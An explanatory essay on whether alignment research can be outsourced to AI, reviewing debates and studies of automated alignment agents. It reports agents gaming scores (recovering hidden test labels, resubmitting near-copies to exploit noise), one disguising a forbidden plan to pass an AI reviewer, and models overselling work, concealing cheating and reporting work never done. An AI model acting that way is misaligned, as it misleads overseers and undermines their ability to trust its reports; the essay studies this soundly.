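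Some people hope that alignment will turn out to be mostly mathematics. One commenter said they would be comfortable overseeing a team of AIs trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and thought a large part of alignment might be similar. But alignment lacks the kind of precise, agreed statement that the Riemann hypothesis has long had. An engineer with 45 years of experience replied that designs rarely behave as expected in the real world, and that aligning a superintelligence has to work the first time.

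### Does delegation depend on easy judging?

Another commenter accused Wentworth of showing only that some properties are hard to check and then claiming that most important ones are. Wentworth replied that he did not need the larger claim, because even one property that people cannot check for would stop them from outsourcing an AI's alignment if their survival depended on the AI having it. His candidates included whether the AI is strategically deceiving people and whether its concept of "human" still matches ours in new situations.

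The commenter replied that strategic deception takes many forms, and people can detect some of them. A lab that found its training kept producing the simpler forms could stop, learn more about them and change its methods. But the commenter thought a lab determined to build a powerful AI regardless would probably not catch everything. By then the two sides were fairly close on how well people can check. Another participant observed that they disagreed more about whether a company would stop, and expected many to deploy the AI anyway.

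Wentworth may also have misdescribed Christiano. The commenter who accused Wentworth of switching between claims did not believe that Christiano thinks checking is generally easy. The commenter noted that Christiano considers it hard to tell whether someone is good at their job, and hires accordingly. Christiano did not reply in the thread, but his 2022 remark that alignment was somewhere in the middle fits the commenter's account better than Wentworth's.

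Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, made the most useful objection. Wentworth had argued against "verification is easy", while Shah and Christiano claim only that verification is easier than generation. Shah argued that a refrigerator's hidden defects count against this claim only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than finding them.

He also argued that the case for delegation does not depend much on research being easy to judge. In his scenario, AI improves gradually whatever alignment researchers do, and each new level of ability brings new problems. At some point people have AIs twice as smart as they are and need to align AIs four times as smart. If they failed to align the first AIs, more research by humans alone probably will not save them, but if they succeeded, those AIs can surely improve their chances of aligning the next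 ones.

Shah's argument works better against human-only research than against Wentworth's worry about slop. An AI that is trying to help can still produce subtly wrong alignment research, and the people in charge may trust that research more because they believe they have aligned the AI. Shah also takes the pace of AI progress as given. Slowing it down would be another option if people could do it, and he agreed that the difficulty of checking research matters for deciding whether to try.

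*rohinmshah's shortform* compares AI-driven alignment research to hiring. Shah wants to hire people more competent than he is because they will tend to do better work. One risk is that someone's work looks good only because he is bad at evaluating it. He thinks this risk is more severe with AI, but that he should take precautions rather than refuse to hire. Wentworth's view is closer to this than his tone suggests. He thought Christiano was almost certainly wrong about checking, but he still saw a real chance that outsourcing most alignment work to AI would succeed.

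### Grading how an AI changes its mind

In *Training AI to do alignment research* (2025), the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer proposed that people who do not know which conclusions are right could instead grade how the AI reaches them. He calls this training for truth-seeking. Developers give AI agents research questions and score how well they respond to evidence and whether they spot the important uncertainties. Graders need to recognise when an agent is improving its beliefs, even if their own beliefs about the answer are inaccurate.

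Graders may still reward agents for agreeing with them, so Clymer would choose questions on which graders have no strong opinions, such as "how will student loan policies affect university enrollment?" rather than "should guns be legalized?" Developers would also train several agents under slightly different conditions. When developers faced a decision such as whether to deploy a new model, these agents would do the equivalent of many months of human research, debate the results and give a joint answer.

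Clymer wants developers to test the method before relying on it. They could leave everything after 2020 out of the training data, then see whether the agents make better forecasts than people and rediscover the main results in various fields. He would especially check how much of the alignment research from 2020 to 2025 they could rediscover. This is a much better test than asking whether the agents' reasoning sounds sensible, because the developers already know how the forecasts turned out. But it only covers results that people have already recognised as good.

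He acknowledges that an agent might learn to reason well on questions people can grade and then flatter people on harder ones. The method works only if the agents are not seriously misaligned at the start and do not become so as their research gets harder. They need only be about as earnest as the human researchers they replace, and he hopes that they will monitor and correct one another.

A critic replied that this still produces slop, because the agents would learn to look as if they were weighing evidence well, and it takes time and expertise to tell whether they really are. Clymer answered that agents trained to improve their work would look for subtle mistakes, at least the kinds that people can identify. His answer does not cover the mistakes people cannot identify, which are the ones Wentworth is worried about.

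The same critic thought Clymer's main error was to treat AIs as either basically earnest or secretly scheming. In the critic's view, many will be somewhere in between, with unclear goals or goals that change with their surroundings, and a group of such agents could drift in ways nobody intended. Clymer pointed out that people are like this too, yet human institutions often move in reasonable directions over time. The critic said we have a lot of experience with how people change their minds and almost none with how AIs do. Another commenter added that an agent may be able to tell original research from questions people already know how to grade, so it could pass Clymer's tests on past research and still behave differently when nobody knows the answer.

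## Which alignment research can be checked, and how AI systems have performed at it

How much these worries matter depends on how much alignment research people can judge only by thinking about it. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from AI, tried to work this out in 2025 by sorting research by how people check it. He mostly set scheming aside and considered an AI that could do alignment research as well as the best human experts. People might still fail to get such work from it because it games their scoring, flatters them, or produces something they don't know how to assess.

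The easiest work to check is what Carlsmith calls "number go up" research, where a single figure measures success. Some alignment research takes this form, such as reducing how often a model cheats on its tasks. In normal science, such as biology or physics, researchers also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. But they can run more experiments and check one another's mathematics, and they have a good record of eventually agreeing. Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is like normal science.

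He calls the rest conceptual research. Experiments and formal proof don't help much with it, so people can only think and argue, as they do in philosophy, and they often disagree for a very long time. In alignment, it includes working out how future AI might go wrong in ways nobody can test yet.

Carlsmith hopes to automate the experimental research first and use it to get better at judging the rest. A lab with a huge supply of automated researchers could test many ways for AI to help people evaluate arguments. It could also study how models trained on checkable tasks behave on uncheckable ones, and look inside them for signs of deception. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. But someone still has to judge from the experimental results whether the AI is safe, and he considers that partly conceptual work.

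He is also somewhat reassured that companies want AI to do biology and other sciences, where the work is hard to judge too. They will spend a lot on finding ways to judge it, though perhaps too late to help with alignment.

### Checking that nothing is missing

In a comment on the essay, Wentworth argued that normal science relies on conceptual thinking much more than this suggests. His example was trying to find out how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters after releasing them. Some sources gave about one millisecond and others about ten. He concluded that the lower figure actually measures how quickly the neurotransmitter leaves the gap between two cells. The people who reported that figure had assumed that reabsorption clears the gap, but he thinks most of the neurotransmitter drifts away.

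A researcher who trusted only experiments could repeat both measurements, get the same two numbers, and conclude that biology is messy. To find the mistake, someone has to suspect that an experiment doesn't measure what the experimenters think it does. Wentworth expects the same flaw in some experimental alignment research.

Carlsmith agreed that this kind of thinking matters, but he classifies research by how people can check it rather than by the thinking it takes. Einstein's relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but he doesn't count it as conceptual research because people could test its predictions. Biologists could probably also test an AI's suggestion that the neurotransmitter drifts away.

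Wentworth's reply is the strongest point in the exchange. If he asks an AI whether a paper is missing a key idea and it names one, he can usually check whether it is right, but if it says the paper looks good, he cannot check that nothing is missing. He had already had this problem when language models failed to mention a basic confusion in his own work.

Carlsmith thought the same difficulty would affect research into making AI more capable, and he wanted a reason to expect alignment research to be affected more. Wentworth roughly agreed that if training leaves an AI bad at conceptual work, it should also leave it rather bad at normal science. Another participant suggested a lower standard, an AI that misses only slightly more than human researchers do. People can partly measure this by planting errors.

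Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to a range of AI systems. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and together they found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. This fits Wentworth's worry well, but human reviewers in controlled trials found only between a quarter and a third of the planted errors or weaknesses, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of the field. Those trials used different papers and errors, so the comparison is rough.

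A clean report from an AI reviewer is therefore some evidence that a paper is sound. Suppose half of all papers contain a serious error, and a reviewer catches 71% of them and never raises a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance that the paper has a serious error falls from 50% to about 22%. If the reviewer catches only 30%, it falls to about 41%. If the error is a kind of omission that the reviewer never notices, it stays at 50%. Adding reviewers may help less than hoped, since the survey also cites a panel of nine AI judges that made the same mistakes so often that it was equivalent to about two independent votes.

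### Learning from a weaker teacher

Anthropic has tested its automated alignment researchers mainly on work of the "number go up" kind. In April 2026 Wen and colleagues reported on agents that had to train a stronger model using only a weaker model's labels, some of which were wrong. Both models were small, and their main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

The researchers scored each method by the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

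PGR = (strong model's score − weak teacher's score) / (strong model's score with true labels − weak teacher's score)

A PGR of 0 means the strong model did only as well as its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on the true labels. If the teacher gets 60% of the answers right, and the strong model gets 75% with the new method and 80% with true labels, the method has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points between the teacher's score and the true-label score, so the PGR is 0.75.

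Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 agent-hours that cost about $18,000. The agents had more working hours and were free to invent new methods, but the difference is still very large. In one of their better methods, the strong model trained only on the half of the examples whose labels best matched how it already grouped similar examples.

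Wen and colleagues said they spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have spent devising them. This is good evidence for Leike's view of evaluation, at least for this kind of research. The researchers also expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce methods that people struggle to verify.

Not all the methods worked on other tasks. Anthropic reported that the best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production systems, it improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They tried only one method and suspected they had not set it up well, so this is weak evidence that the ideas fail on larger models.

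The agents also gamed the score in ways the researchers had not predicted. On mathematics, one agent ignored the weak teacher and chose the most common answer to each problem, because that answer was usually right. On code, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some agents recovered hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers caught these tricks and disqualified the entries. But some of the shortcuts had also worked on the harder questions set aside to test whether a method generalised, so someone who looked only at the scores could easily have mistaken them for sound methods.

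### Ten failures with benchmarks

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten common problems to fix, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and trying them on a small model. Three to five benchmarks measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. For example, a method that raises a model from 60% to 90% honest closes 75% of the gap.

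The researchers combined the benchmark scores using a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The best method for each problem closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The lowest figure was for giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and the highest was for exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. For all ten problems, the best method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

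Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers never saw a result and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, and Chen and colleagues say they do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

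Another of their tests is more relevant to Wentworth's claim that the client's understanding limits the result. They started 30 new runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. For this kind of work, the client's ideas about how to solve the problem seem to add little.

A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 runs (2.4%) for cheating, and the researchers excluded them. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Some agents built training data that copied the benchmark's format, and some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI that reviewed their proposals. The true rate could be higher because the monitor counts only the cheating it detects, though the agents made little effort to hide it.

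The experiment closest to Leike's plan had a slightly weaker model align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and the result covers only those ten problems.

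These studies show that people can outsource some alignment research to AI and get better results than they would have got themselves. But people who understood the problems chose the benchmarks, hid the test data and looked for cheating, so the studies don't show that an ignorant client could do the same. For its April study, Anthropic deliberately picked a task that was unusually easy to score, and it said the result was "certainly not" a sign that its models were general-purpose alignment scientists. As evaluation becomes the bottleneck, Wentworth's client would still have to know what to measure, because without a benchmark the agents have nothing to improve.

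Even experts can misread what their agents have done. Arcadia Impact, whose alignment team runs similar experiments, described three cases in August. In one, the researcher thought every agent had done valuable work and missed one that had submitted near-copies of its method to exploit noise in the score. In another, agents had to write a blog post for AI judges, and they kept resubmitting almost the same text even after the researchers told them to stop. The researcher dismissed a repeat of that run as worthless, but it contained some real research. In the best run, the agents reached the top score almost immediately, then invented harder tests for themselves and produced a correct and useful result. Three cases are too few to show how common such misjudgements are, but they are real examples of the unnoticed failure that Wentworth illustrated only with invented ones.

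### Research without a score

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make Wentworth's worry about slop more precise in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe even if no AI is scheming. They are concerned with "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

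One such task is deciding what an experiment on today's models implies about a more capable AI that nobody can safely test. Another is combining evidence from many papers. If ten papers each double the odds that a new AI is safe, together they multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, if they are independent, but they may do little more than double them if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption. People who wrongly treat the papers as independent could therefore badly overestimate the AI's safety, even if no single paper contains a mistake.

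Human researchers make these errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to catch. Training on human approval leaves the mistakes that people tend to miss, and copies of one model share its blind spots. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent building a test for scheming might choose a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. These predictions are plausible, but nobody has yet measured whether AI-written alignment research contains more undetected errors than human work. The four researchers do not want to abandon automation, but they want better ways to train and supervise AI on these tasks first.

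Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks a milder version of the problem already exists. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), he reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work on difficult tasks, left parts unfinished without saying so, and sometimes cheated. AI reviewers helped, but misleading write-ups sometimes fooled them. In one case, he asked a model to merge several solutions and describe how they differed. It did not clearly tell him that one of them cheated, though it said so as soon as he asked.

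Greenblatt does not think the models were deliberately sabotaging his work. He was using them on unusual tasks at the limit of their abilities, and they are now several versions old. He gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, but thought it very likely to persist on tasks where even experts often disagree.

Experts can recognise some bad AI research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. AI reviewers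 had pointed out many of the same problems, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

The researchers judging the AI-written papers had spent months on the same questions, so they were about as well informed as clients could be. They knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. Still, Leike could take some encouragement from the AI's engineering work. In *Alignment is not solved* he argued that automating engineering would let researchers get much more done even if AI lacked their taste in research. He suggested that AI could make up for poor taste by trying many ideas, discarding the uninteresting results and repeating the best experiments.

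Proposals seem to be harder to judge than finished work. Earlier studies had found that experts sometimes rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas from either human experts or a language model, and reviewers assessed the results without knowing which ideas came from the model. After the experiments, scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones. Models have improved a lot since then, but the study shows that expert reviewers can overrate AI proposals more than human ones. The experiments corrected that mistake, but conceptual alignment research has no experimental step that could do the same.

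### Breakthroughs in fields that people can check

A commenter responded to Wentworth's worry about slop by arguing that labs will also test their AI on problems with checkable answers. If an AI elegantly solves old puzzles in physics or biology, people will know that it can produce more than slop. Wentworth answered that the same AI could make real breakthroughs in those fields and still produce slop in alignment. He again blamed training that rewards an AI for appealing to its judges' biases, and noted that AI already did best in mathematics and programming contests, where checking is easiest.

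Mathematics is the clearest case of research that can be checked, because AI systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof write proofs in a formal language that a computer can verify line by line. A verified proof of a hard theorem is not slop, and it weakens the argument that AI will fail at alignment because it cannot reason well.

But such a proof is much weaker evidence about what the AI will do when nobody can check its answer. Mathematicians don't need to know how often the AI is wrong, because a proof checker can reject a thousand bad attempts and keep the good one, but alignment researchers do need to know this when they read an argument that a new system is safe.

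So far, results in research that is harder to check mostly fit Wentworth's prediction. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine AI agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, under conditions set by scientists who had worked on the originals. None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, according to an AI judge, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agents had not done or gave numbers that contradicted their own records. However, the agent running GPT-6 Astra passed that check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed it. Stronger models may therefore be getting more honest, at least when a scientist has specified what honesty requires.

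Some researchers are trying to create a better training signal for conceptual work. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) collects ratings of 951 critiques, on the theory that people can judge an argument in context even when they cannot tell whether its conclusion is true. AI judges could rate far more arguments than people can, but they may be too generous. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models propose counterexamples to definitions of 20 concepts, a standard exercise in philosophy. An AI judge accepted about twice as many as human experts did. A model trained on that judge's ratings would probably learn to write many counterexamples that experts reject.
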